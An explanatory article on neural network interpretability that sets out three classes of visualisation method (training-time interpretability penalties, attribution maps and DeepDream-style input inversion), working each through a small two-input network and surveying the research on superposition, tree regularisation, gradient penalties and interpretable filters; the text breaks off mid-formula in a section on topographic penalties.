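# Three classes of neural network visualisation: training-time regularisation, attribution on pre-trained models, and DeepDream-style inversion

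## What there is to see inside a neural network

Neural network visualisation methods show people what a trained network responds to and how it arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the trained network applies. Those rules exist only as numbers, often billions of them. Some methods change the training so that the resulting numbers are easier to interpret, some score each part of an input by how much it affected the output, and some search for inputs that strongly activate a chosen part of the network. A network with two inputs is enough to introduce most of the small vocabulary these methods share.

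### Units, weights and layers

A *unit*, which many papers call a neuron, is one number that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The best-known is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(5) = 5 and ReLU(−2) = 0. The value of a unit on a particular input is its *activation*. Units at the same stage of the computation form a *layer*, and a deep network has many layers, each computed from the activations of the one before.

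Here is a complete network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two units in the middle and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = 2·h1 − h2

The weights into h1 are 1 and 1, the weights into h2 are 1 and −1, and the weights into the output y are 2 and −1. All the biases are zero, and the output has no ReLU. On the input (3, 1), h1 is ReLU(4) = 4 and h2 is ReLU(2) = 2, so y = 2·4 − 2 = 6. Researchers call this calculation, from input to output, a *forward pass*.

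ReLU makes large networks hard to read because a unit can be at zero on one input and active on another, so the effect of a weight depends on the input. If the layers computed only weighted sums, anyone could multiply out the weights into a single weighted sum and see how much each part of the input counts.

### Training, and two kinds of gradient

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the *training loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. At each step the computer calculates the *gradient* of the loss, which measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

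The smallest network has one weight and computes y = w·x. Suppose w is 2, x is 5 and the right answer is 12. The output is 10, and the loss, measured as squared error, is 4. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is 2·(10 − 12)·5 = −20, so raising w lowers the loss. Subtracting 0.01 times the gradient from w raises it to 2.2, which brings the output to 11 and the loss to 1.

Researchers can also take the gradient with respect to the input. Because w is 2, y changes by 2 for each unit of change in x, so the gradient of y with respect to x is 2, while its gradient with respect to w is 5. Following the weight gradient changes the network, whereas researchers use the input gradient on an unchanged network to measure how sensitive the output is to each part of a given input, or to find how to alter that input so that the output rises. For an image classifier, the input gradient has one number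 per pixel and colour, so researchers can display it as an image.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

Much of the work on visualisation developed around *convolutional networks*, which process an image by sliding a small grid of weights, called a *filter*, across it and computing a weighted sum at each position. Because the weights are the same at every position, a 5 by 5 filter needs only 25 weights to cover a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, whereas a unit connected to every pixel needs 10,000. A filter's activations across all positions make up a *channel*, which researchers often treat as a single unit.

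First-layer filters are easy to look at. In a network that takes colour images, each of these filters has a red, a green and a blue weight at every position, so we can print it as a small colour picture. If the left half of the picture is bright and the right half is dark, the filter activates most strongly at vertical edges where the image is also bright on the left and dark on the right.

This stops working in the second layer. Suppose the first layer has 64 channels. A second-layer filter then has 64 weights at each position, and they multiply the activations of edge and colour detectors instead of red, green and blue values, so the filter can't be printed as a colour picture. To interpret it, a reader would first have to know what each of the 64 channels responds to, then repeat the process for the third layer, with a ReLU at every stage. Researchers therefore turned to indirect methods.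 In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the modern effort back to Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 work on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers detected edges and that deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns.

Current language models are *transformers*, and their weights do not look like pictures in any layer. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. The embedding passes through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step carries information between token positions, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both steps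 add their results to the running sum. The model uses the final sum to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

The units of a transformer are usually the activations inside the MLP, just after its non-linear function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that applying a linear transformation to an embedding and reversing it in the next set of weights leaves the model unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate of an embedding to be meaningful. A non-linear function that acts on each unit separately breaks this symmetry. The choice of units also matters in practice. When Arora and colleagues looked for the values inside Llama 3.1 8B that determine its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are", they needed about a hundred times fewer among the MLP's activations than among its outputs.

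### Units that respond to several things

A researcher can catalogue a network's units instead of its weights by collecting the inputs that strongly activate each unit. The catalogue would be a parts list for the network only if every unit responded to one *feature*, meaning one property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call such units *monosemantic* and report that many units, especially in transformers, are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A well-known example, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

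The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues showed that it can happen by training very small networks on artificial data. A network received a list of five feature values, x, compressed it to two numbers with a weight matrix W, and then tried to restore the original five:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The loss was the squared error between x and x′, weighted by feature importance. Each feature has a direction in the two-dimensional space of h, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners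 of a pentagon.

Sparsity matters because features that share too few dimensions can be misread when several are active at once. Suppose five features are stored in two dimensions, as directions of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart, and one feature is active with value 1. The reading along its own direction is 1, but the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31 each, and those along the two far ones are −0.81. These false readings for absent features are called *interference*. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the small positive ones but also reduces the true reading to 0.69. A single active feature can therefore still be read well enough. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero. The absent feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62,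 which stays positive after the bias, so the output shows only a feature that was absent. If features are active rarely enough, such errors are also rare, and the benefit of storing five features instead of two outweighs them.

This trade-off improves in larger spaces, because the number of directions almost at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to explain that when there are more features than units, the features cannot each have their own unit, which leads directly to polysemantic units.

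Polysemantic units are not proof of superposition, however. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, stress that such units can appear even when a network has enough room for its features, as happens in the two-input network above. Let x1 and x2 be two unrelated features. Wherever both middle units are active, x1 contributes to (h1, h2) along the direction (1, 1) and x2 along (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, and there are as many units as features, so nothing is in superposition. Yet both units respond to both features, because the features lie at an angle to the units. Noise during training can have a similar effect, by encouraging a network to spread one feature over several units for redundancy. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real trained network.

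### How common are they?

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the question is still unsettled. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the evidence for superposition as ample and cites word embeddings such as that of "tie", which is roughly a sum of several meanings, including clothing and sports results. This is good evidence for shared directions in embeddings, but embeddings have no units in the sense above. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

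Cammarata, who had helped to establish the idea, challenged it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The early work had found polysemantic units in the image classifier InceptionV1, and almost none of the units in its last layer had been interpretable. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary later improvements to its architecture, and judged 99 to 100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of unit "poles" (a unit's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. Many of the remaining oddities seemed to come from units expanding what they respond to during training. For example, a unit for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which seems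 unrelated to "iy" without that history.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers on a narrower question. They studied the expert layers of another Qwen model, which are divided into blocks of units, only a few of which the model uses for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these layers, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most units had a single dominant role, but some were polysemantic. Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applying the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of units needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000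 to about 286,000. An explanation that lists every unit that matters would therefore get longer as models grow. Neither measurement shows whether each unit has one meaning, since even a small set of active units could be polysemantic.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what units add to a language model's output as well as what activates them. One unit in a Llama model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A unit can still contribute unrelated concepts at different times, so the finding narrows the problem of polysemantic units without removing it.

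Present evidence shows that networks can use superposition, and the toy models show exactly how. Its contribution to confusing units in large models is unknown, but probably smaller than most researchers assumed in 2023. Many of them responded to these units by studying features extracted with sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a longer list of mostly inactive features.

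### One decision or the whole network

A doctor who uses a network to read scans may want to know why it flagged a particular patient. A hospital deciding whether to buy the network wants to know what it relies on in general, including for new patients. Researchers call the first kind of question *local* and the second *global*. In the two-input network, "why is y equal to 6 at (3, 1)?" is a local question, and "what does h2 respond to?" is a global one. We can answer the global question from the formula, which shows that h2 is positive exactly when x1 is larger than x2. For a unit deep in an image classifier, the formula is too long to read, so researchers have to build up the answer from examples or experiments.

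A local explanation, which covers a single decision, is most easily mistaken for a global description of a unit when the unit is polysemantic. For example, if a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a local explanation for a photograph of a cat may correctly attribute the unit's activity to the cat. But someone who then labels it the cat unit will misinterpret its activity whenever a photograph shows the front of a car.

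## The three classes defined

The output of a neural network depends on its weights and biases, often written θ (theta), and its input, often written x. Visualisation methods fall into three classes according to which of the two they change.

| Class | What stays the same | What changes | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time regularisation | the task and the training examples | θ | a different network | Can a network do this task and also be easy to interpret? |
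| Attribution | θ and one input x | nothing | a score for each part of x | Which parts of this input counted towards this output? |
| DeepDream-style inversion | θ | x | a new input | What kind of input produces a chosen response inside the network? |

### Changing the weights

In training-time regularisation, developers search for the weights that minimise

L(θ) + λΩ(θ)

Here L(θ) is the ordinary training loss, Ω(θ) is a *training penalty* that should be larger for networks that are harder to interpret, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In *Beyond Sparsity*, for example, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) used a penalty based on the average number of yes-or-no questions a decision tree needs to reproduce the network's predictions. They expected this to work because a deep network can usually reach about the same accuracy with many different settings of its weights, some of which may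 be much easier to interpret than others.

The two-input network shows how a penalty selects among them. A simple penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, known as an L1 penalty. The weights are 1, 1, 1, −1, 2 and −1, so the penalty is 7. Suppose that x1 > x2 > 0 in every training example, and that the network gets every answer right. Both middle units are then always active, and the output simplifies to

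y = 2(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = x1 + 3·x2

A network with a single middle unit, h = ReLU(x1 + 3·x2) and y = h, is easier to read and gives the same outputs on all these examples. Its penalty is only 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. Both networks have zero training loss, so L(θ) + λΩ(θ) is lower for the one-unit network at any λ above zero.

The two networks still disagree outside the training examples. On the input (1, 3), the original outputs 8 and the one-unit network outputs 10. So you can't understand a network already in use by training a more readable one, because the new network may behave differently on the inputs that matter.

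### Scoring the parts of one input

Attribution takes a trained network, one input and one output, such as the score for "dog", and assigns a number to each part of the input. The parts may be pixels, patches of an image or words. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a vector whose signs and sizes indicate how important each part is. For an image, the scores form an *attribution map*, which many papers call a saliency map.

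The simplest scores are the input gradients. At (3, 1), the output of the two-input network is x1 + 3·x2, so the scores are 1 for x1 and 3 for x2. At (1, 3), h2 is zero and the output is 2(x1 + x2), so both scores are 2. The scores differ between the two points because each set describes how the network handles one particular input. Zhang and colleagues likewise note that a given pixel in an image does not always contribute to the output in a similar way.

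Some attribution methods run the network on altered copies of the input, such as a photograph with a grey square over part of it. These methods still count as attribution because researchers use the altered copies only to score parts of the original input.

### Searching for a new input

In DeepDream-style inversion, researchers keep the weights fixed and search for the input that maximises

φ(x) − R(x)

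The function φ (phi) measures the response of interest, which may be the activation of one unit, the activity of a whole layer or the score for a class. R is an *image prior*, which is larger for images that look less natural. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the Google blog post that introduced the technique behind DeepDream, describes gradually changing random noise into what a network classifies as a banana. It reports that this works poorly unless the image is constrained, for example by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

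To find an input that activates h2 in the two-input network, take φ = h2 and R = ½(x1² + x2²). Wherever x1 is larger than x2, the quantity to maximise is

x1 − x2 − ½(x1² + x2²)

It peaks at (1, −1), where h2 is 2. Without R there would be no peak, since doubling both inputs always doubles h2. The result correctly suggests that h2 responds to a high x1 and a low x2. But many other inputs also activate h2, including (5, 4), where neither number is low.

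Attribution and inversion can use the same calculation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did both with the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. To make a saliency map, they calculated the gradient once for an existing photograph and displayed the gradient's magnitude at each pixel. To make an image of a class, they started from an image of zeros and repeatedly used the gradient to adjust the image to raise the score. They compared this procedure to training, with the image changing instead of the weights.

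### Two meanings of "regularisation"

In most of machine learning, regularisation means adding a term, such as the L1 penalty, to the training loss so that a network predicts better on new data. Such terms may also make a network easier to interpret, but Wu and colleagues stress that this is not guaranteed. A method belongs to the class of training-time regularisation if its developers chose the penalty to make the network more interpretable.

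Papers on synthesised images also use "regularisation" for image priors. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, searched for an "L2-regularised image" by subtracting a multiple of the sum of the squared pixel values from the class score. The same formula applied to weights is a standard training penalty. In the two-input network, the squared weights sum to 9 for any input, while the squared values of the input (3, 1) sum to 10 for any weights. A stronger penalty on the weights changes the network, whereas a stronger penalty on the pixels changes only the synthesised image.

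Papers use Ω for different kinds of penalty. The symbol in brackets is the reliable clue to which kind is meant, because it shows what the penalty applies to. Wu and colleagues write Ω(W) for their penalty on a network's weights, and Zhang and colleagues write Ω(x) for a penalty on a synthesised image. Zhang and colleagues also write Ω(g) when describing LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model g to the network's behaviour around one input. This penalty keeps g simple and affects neither the network nor the image.

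### Two meanings of "inversion"

Inversion can mean searching for an input that makes a chosen part of a network respond as strongly as possible, which is *activation maximisation*. It can also mean recording the activations that an image produces and searching for an input that reproduces them, which is *representation inversion*. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, showed that both fit one formula. Let Φ(x) be the activations of a layer on the input x, and Φ₀ its activations on the original image. Apart from a scaling constant, the two methods differ only in what they maximise:

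- activation maximisation: φ(x) = Φᵢ(x), the activation of unit i
- representation inversion: φ(x) = −‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖², which is zero when the activations match exactly and negative otherwise

Activation maximisation helps to show what a unit responds to, and representation inversion shows how much information about the input is still present at a given layer. In the two-input network, the input (3, 1) gives the middle activations (4, 2). No information has been lost, because x1 + x2 = 4 and x1 − x2 = 2 have only one solution. The input (1, 3) gives (4, 0), as do (2, 2), (0, 4) and every other input whose sum is 4 and whose x2 is at least as large as x1. For these inputs, the middle layer retains the sum of the two numbers but not how it divides between them, which maximising h1 or h2 would not reveal.

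Authors disagree about whether to group feature inversion and activation maximisation together. Mahendran and Vedaldi use one algorithm for both but reserve the word "inversion" for reproducing activations. *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron* (2019) lists the two methods as separate approaches. The name "DeepDream-style inversion" covers both methods because researchers keep the weights fixed and search for an input in each.

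The name DeepDream has a similar problem, since people sometimes use "deep dream" for activation maximisation in general, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note. But the pictures that made the name famous, such as those of animals emerging from clouds, began as ordinary photographs. Mordvintsev and colleagues chose a layer and repeatedly enhanced whatever that layer had detected in the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat this as a third variant, caricaturisation. It fits the same definition, with φ measuring the patterns that are already active.

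### Other ways of dividing the field

The three classes combine two older distinctions, one of which concerns timing. Zhang and colleagues separate *active* methods, which change a network's architecture or training, from *passive* methods, which start from a trained network. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) make nearly the same distinction, between *intrinsic* and *post hoc* methods, in *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works.

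The other distinction applies only to trained networks. *Feature Visualization* (Distill, 2017) separates attribution from feature visualisation, which uses example inputs to show what a network or part of it responds to. Metrics Lab's teaching post *Interpretable Deep Learning Part I* (2020) comes closest to combining the two distinctions. It divides methods into intrinsic and post hoc, and gives feature visualisation and feature attribution as post hoc examples.

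An older scheme, from *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016), divides methods differently, into input modification, deconvolutional methods and input reconstruction. The table shows where four methods belong in each scheme.

| Method | Grün and colleagues | *Feature Visualization* | Zhang and colleagues | Räuker and colleagues |
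|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree penalty (training-time regularisation) | no group | no group | active, rules | intrinsic, subnetworks |
| Covering part of an image (attribution) | input modification | attribution | passive, attribution | outside the survey |
| Gradient map (attribution) | deconvolutional | attribution | passive, attribution | outside the survey |
| Activation maximisation (inversion) | input reconstruction | feature visualisation | passive, hidden semantics | post hoc, neurons |

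Grün and colleagues have no group for training-time methods, and they divide attribution into two groups. Input modification methods treat the network as a black box, changing the input and measuring how the output or an inner layer changes. Deconvolutional methods start from an activation and work backwards through the layers to calculate how much each earlier unit contributed. A single attribution class therefore combines methods that need different access to the model. If a company lets outsiders send inputs and see outputs but keeps the weights private, they can use input modification but not deconvolutional methods. The third group, input reconstruction, contains both activation maximisation and representation inversion, so it corresponds closely to DeepDream-style inversion.

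Zhang and colleagues say that penalties are the most common active method, but their active category also includes networks with extra parts, such as a layer that compares each input with a set of learned prototypes. Their passive category includes methods that extract if-then rules from a network and methods that explain a decision by identifying influential training examples. None of these fits the definition of attribution or inversion given above.

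The larger difference is that Zhang and colleagues treat timing as only one of three dimensions. The second is the form of the explanation, which may be an example, an attribution, the meaning of a hidden unit or a rule. The third is its scope, from local to global. This gives 24 combinations, and their overview lists methods for 14 of them. Some of those methods are both active and attributional, because developers change the training to get better attributions from the finished network. A list of three classes obscures this overlap, because "training-time" describes when someone intervenes and "attribution" describes what they get.

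Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network that each one explains: weights, neurons, subnetworks or *latent representations*, meaning the activations of a layer taken together. They argue that for engineers with a practical goal, how a technique operates on a network usually matters more than whether it is applied during or after training. Their scheme therefore spreads training-time methods across several headings. It also groups activation maximisation with other ways of studying a single neuron, such as searching a dataset for images that activate it, or *ablation*, which means switching it off to see what changes. This grouping would be more useful to someone investigating one suspicious neuron than the three classes, which separate these techniques and have no obvious place for ablation.

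Older papers need careful reading because "feature visualisation" once had a much wider meaning. Grün and colleagues apply the term to all three of their groups, two of which are attribution methods. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) uses it for both activation maximisation and saliency maps. *Feature Visualization* notes that attribution had also been called feature visualisation, and that the field did not yet have standard terminology.

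## Adding an interpretability penalty to the training loss

An interpretability penalty adds a computable number to the training loss that is meant to be lower when a network is easier to interpret. This number is a proxy, because nobody has a formula for how well a person will understand a network. Researchers have tried penalising the length of a decision tree, the sensitivity of the output to irrelevant inputs, the spread of a filter's activations across an image, and the differences between neighbouring units.

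### Decision trees that imitate the network

A decision tree makes a prediction by asking yes-or-no questions about single inputs, such as "is x2 above 2?", with each answer determining the next question. People can work through a short tree by hand, so Wu and colleagues trained networks whose predictions a short tree can imitate. They call this tree regularisation. To calculate the penalty for a given set of weights W, they follow three steps:

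1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and round each prediction to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to the inputs and the rounded predictions, and prune any branches that do not help on separate data.
3. Count how many questions the tree asks about each input, and take the average:

Ω(W) = (1/N) Σₙ PathLength(tree, xₙ)

*Beyond Sparsity: Tree Regularization of Deep Models for Interpretability* trains a network with a penalty based on a decision tree that imitates its predictions. The penalty is the average number of questions needed to reach a prediction in that tree. The paper uses this average rather than the total number of questions in the tree because a tree that needs few questions for most cases may still need a long branch for a few unusual ones.

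Suppose the two-input network is a classifier that outputs "yes" when y is above 6. Where x1 > x2 > 0, y is x1 + 3·x2, so the boundary between yes and no is a sloping line. Each split in a decision tree tests only one input, so the tree can only approximate the slope with a staircase of many splits. If the network computed 3·x2 instead, a single split testing whether x2 is above 2 would reproduce every output.

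Gradient descent can't reduce Ω directly. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the fitted tree exactly as it was, and occasionally changes it abruptly, so there is no useful gradient to follow. Wu and colleagues' solution was a second, much smaller network, Ω̂, which takes all the weights of the main network as its input and estimates the path length. They trained it on pairs of weights and true path lengths, minimising

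Σⱼ (Ω(Wⱼ) − Ω̂(Wⱼ))²

plus a small penalty on its own weights. The main network then minimises its ordinary loss plus λΩ̂(W), which does have a gradient. Examples for the small network are scarce at first, since each training step of the main network supplies only one new set of weights. Wu and colleagues added randomly chosen weights and weights from separate, unpenalised training runs. Later in training they discarded old examples, which described a network that no longer existed.

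The researchers tested the method mainly on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. One task used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis to predict five outcomes, including death and the need for a ventilator. A sepsis specialist examined the resulting trees. The ventilator tree relied on four measures of breathing, which the specialist considered sensible. The tree for deaths in hospital was stranger. It gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some young patients with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. One specialist's reaction is weak evidence that the trees help doctors in general, but it does show that an expert can check a tree against medical knowledge in a way they can't with a table of weights.

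Shortening the trees made the model less accurate. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without a penalty, the average path lengths of the trees for the five sepsis outcomes added up to 94, and the AUC for ventilation was 0.88. A penalty that cut the total to 48 reduced the AUC to 0.83, and one that cut the total to 26 reduced the AUC to 0.68.

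The trees also imitate their networks imperfectly, agreeing with them on 81 to 93% of test examples across the twelve outcomes that Wu and colleagues checked. Some of that agreement may only reflect how common one answer is. If a network answers "no" for 90% of patients, a tree that always answers "no" will agree with it 90% of the time. Commenters on the forum post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* asked what a person should conclude when something goes wrong in a case where tree and network disagree. They also asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree is good enough to explain it. Wu and colleagues' reason for keeping it is that their penalised networks were usually more accurate than decision trees of similar length trained directly on the data, though this is the accuracy of the network, not of the tree that a person reads to understand it.

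Using several trees can improve the match where a single tree for all inputs fits badly. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) divides the inputs into regions that people already recognise and penalises the length of a separate tree for each region.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A short tree can still split on the wrong features. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It learned that asthma lowered the risk, because patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor would know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and Ross and colleagues wanted a way to use such knowledge in training.

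In their method, an expert marks the parts of each training example that should not affect the answer. The marks form a table A, in which A_nd is 1 if input d is irrelevant in example n and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)²

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k for example n. The derivative is an input gradient, and multiplying it by A_nd removes the unmarked inputs from the sum, so the penalty grows only when the network is sensitive to something the expert has marked. No second network is necessary, because the input gradient itself changes smoothly enough with the weights for ordinary training to reduce it.

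Ross and colleagues considered the opposite approach, requiring large gradients for relevant inputs. They rejected it because a network that is confident about an example can have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

Ross and colleagues ran their main image experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A small network trained on the ordinary images classified 96% of the test images correctly. They then added a decoy to each image, a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, falling in steps of 25 from 255 for a 0 to 30 for a 9. In the test images, the shade was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55% because the network had learned to use the square. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant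 and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to 96%.

This is good evidence that the penalty changed what the network relied on, since a network still using the squares could not have done so well when their shades were random. But the experiment was a favourable case, because the researchers had planted the decoy and knew exactly which pixels to mark, and the network could instead get the right answer from the strokes of the digit.

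Marking every example may be unnecessary. In a smaller experiment, a network could classify images of 5 by 5 pixels by either of two rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. With ordinary training, it always learned the corner rule. Ross and colleagues switched it to the top-row rule by marking the corners in about 5% of the examples, or in only 50 images (0.2%) if every training step included some marked ones.

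*Right for the Right Reasons* also tests the penalty without an expert to mark the irrelevant inputs. After training one network, the method marks the inputs with the largest gradients as "irrelevant" and trains a second network with a penalty for relying on them. On the decoy images, one round was enough to restore the original accuracy. The method can't identify which solution is better, so an expert has to choose among the networks it produces.

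### What one penalised point leaves untouched

The two-input network shows how much depends on where developers apply the penalty. Write its output weights as a and b, so that y = a·h1 + b·h2, with a = 2 and b = −1 as before. At (3, 1) both middle units are active, and

y = a(x1 + x2) + b(x1 − x2) = (a + b)·x1 + (a − b)·x2

Suppose an expert decides that x1 should not matter at this point. The gradient ∂y/∂x1 is a + b, so the penalty is (a + b)², which equals 1. Its gradient with respect to each of the two weights is 2(a + b) = 2. One training step of size 0.25 on the penalty alone subtracts 0.5 from both, giving a = 1.5 and b = −1.5. The penalty is now zero, and near (3, 1) the network computes

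y = 3·x2

The input x1 has disappeared from the formula. The output at (3, 1) has fallen from 6 to 3, so if 6 was the right answer, the ordinary loss would now pull the weights away from these values. In real training, the ordinary loss and the penalty act together, and the result is a compromise unless some setting of the weights satisfies both.

At (1, 3), however, h2 is zero and y is a(x1 + x2), so ∂y/∂x1 is a, which has only dropped from 2 to 1.5. The network still uses x1 whenever x1 is smaller than x2, and the penalty at (3, 1) does not include this dependence. If the expert also marked x1 at (1, 3), the penalty would include a², and the only output weights that bring both terms to zero are a = 0 and b = 0, which make the network output zero for every input. To ignore x1 and still produce useful output, the network would also have to change its first-layer weights.

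Even at (3, 1), the zero gradient for x1 shows only that small changes to x1 don't affect the output. If x1 decreases from 3 to 0 while x2 stays at 1, the output remains 3 until x1 reaches 1. Then h2 switches off, the other formula applies, and the output falls to 1.5 by the time x1 reaches 0. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this limitation when they describe their gradients as "first-order" explanations.

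A penalty constrains a network at the inputs and in the parts of the network where developers apply it. The decoy experiment succeeded because Ross and colleagues marked the square in every training image and the test images had squares in the same corners.

Wu and colleagues also applied the tree penalty to only part of a model. They combined a recurrent network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model that assigns each moment in a sequence to one of a fixed number of states, and penalised only the network. On recordings of speech, the strongest penalty reduced the network's average path length to zero while the AUC stayed at 0.91. The network had stopped contributing, and the 25-state Markov model was making all the predictions. People can inspect the states of such a model individually, but a path length of zero for the network does not mean that the whole system is simple.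 A tree that imitates a 25-state Markov model trained on its own had an average path length of 58.

### One filter, one part of an object

The tree and gradient penalties concern how outputs depend on inputs, and neither makes the hidden units easier to interpret. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) penalised filters in the last convolutional layers of an image classifier to encourage each one to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head, instead of to both heads and legs.

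For a given image, a filter produces an n by n grid of activations, x. Zhang, Wu and Zhu compare this grid with a set of templates. There is one positive template for each of the n² positions, with its highest value at that position and lower values further away:

tᵢⱼ = τ · max(1 − β·d/n, −1)

Here d is the total number of horizontal and vertical steps from the template's centre, τ is a small positive constant and β is 4. On a 4 by 4 grid, the template is τ at the centre, 0 one step away and −τ everywhere else. A single negative template, with −τ at every position, is for images that do not show the filter's object.

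The fit between a grid and a template is the sum of the products xᵢⱼ·tᵢⱼ. If a filter has an activation of 5 at one position and zero elsewhere, its fit to the template centred there is 5τ. A second activation of 5 three steps away cancels the first, making the fit zero. The negative template fits best when the filter is completely inactive.

The *filter loss* is the negative of the mutual information between the grids and the templates, which measures how much a grid reveals about which template it belongs to. The loss is low when a filter is active in a single place on images of one category and inactive on images of other categories. Training requires no labels for object parts such as heads or legs. It assigns each filter to the category that activates it most, and the loss pushes the filter to respond to one part of that object. During the forward pass, the network also multiplies each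 grid by its best-fitting positive template, which removes activations far from the peak.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu tested the filters on photographs of animals in which people had outlined parts such as heads, torsos and legs. They measured how often the region that strongly activated a filter overlapped substantially with its best-matching part. When the networks had to recognise one kind of animal, the average score rose from 0.50 to 0.77 for VGG-16, a widely used classifier at the time, and from 0.35 to 0.65 for the older AlexNet. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 98.7% to 95.4% on this task, but rose from 89.7% to 91.6% when it had to tell six animals apart.

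These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the filter loss. Zhang, Wu and Zhu also added an extra convolutional layer to the penalised networks and measured the filters after the masking step, which confines activations to a small area whatever the filter has learned. Some of the better overlap with animal parts may come from the mask, and some of the higher accuracy from the extra layer. The test also shows only where a filter is active, not how later layers use it.

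The templates rely on assumptions about what a good filter looks like. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later paper on the method, explains that the loss assumes each image contains a single target object. A filter that correctly detected both dogs in a photograph would fit the templates poorly, as would one that detected fur across a whole animal. The loss also ties each filter to a single category, so a filter cannot represent eyes in general. Zhang, Wu and Zhu left textures and shared parts to future work. A network that needs these features must represent them in other layers or do without them.

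### Putting similar units next to each other

A penalty can also organise units without specifying what any of them should respond to. Researchers had already used *topographic* penalties to give networks something like the maps in the brain's visual cortex, where neighbouring cells tend to have similar functions. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested whether such a penalty also makes a network easier to interpret. They arranged units on a two-dimensional grid and added

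α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

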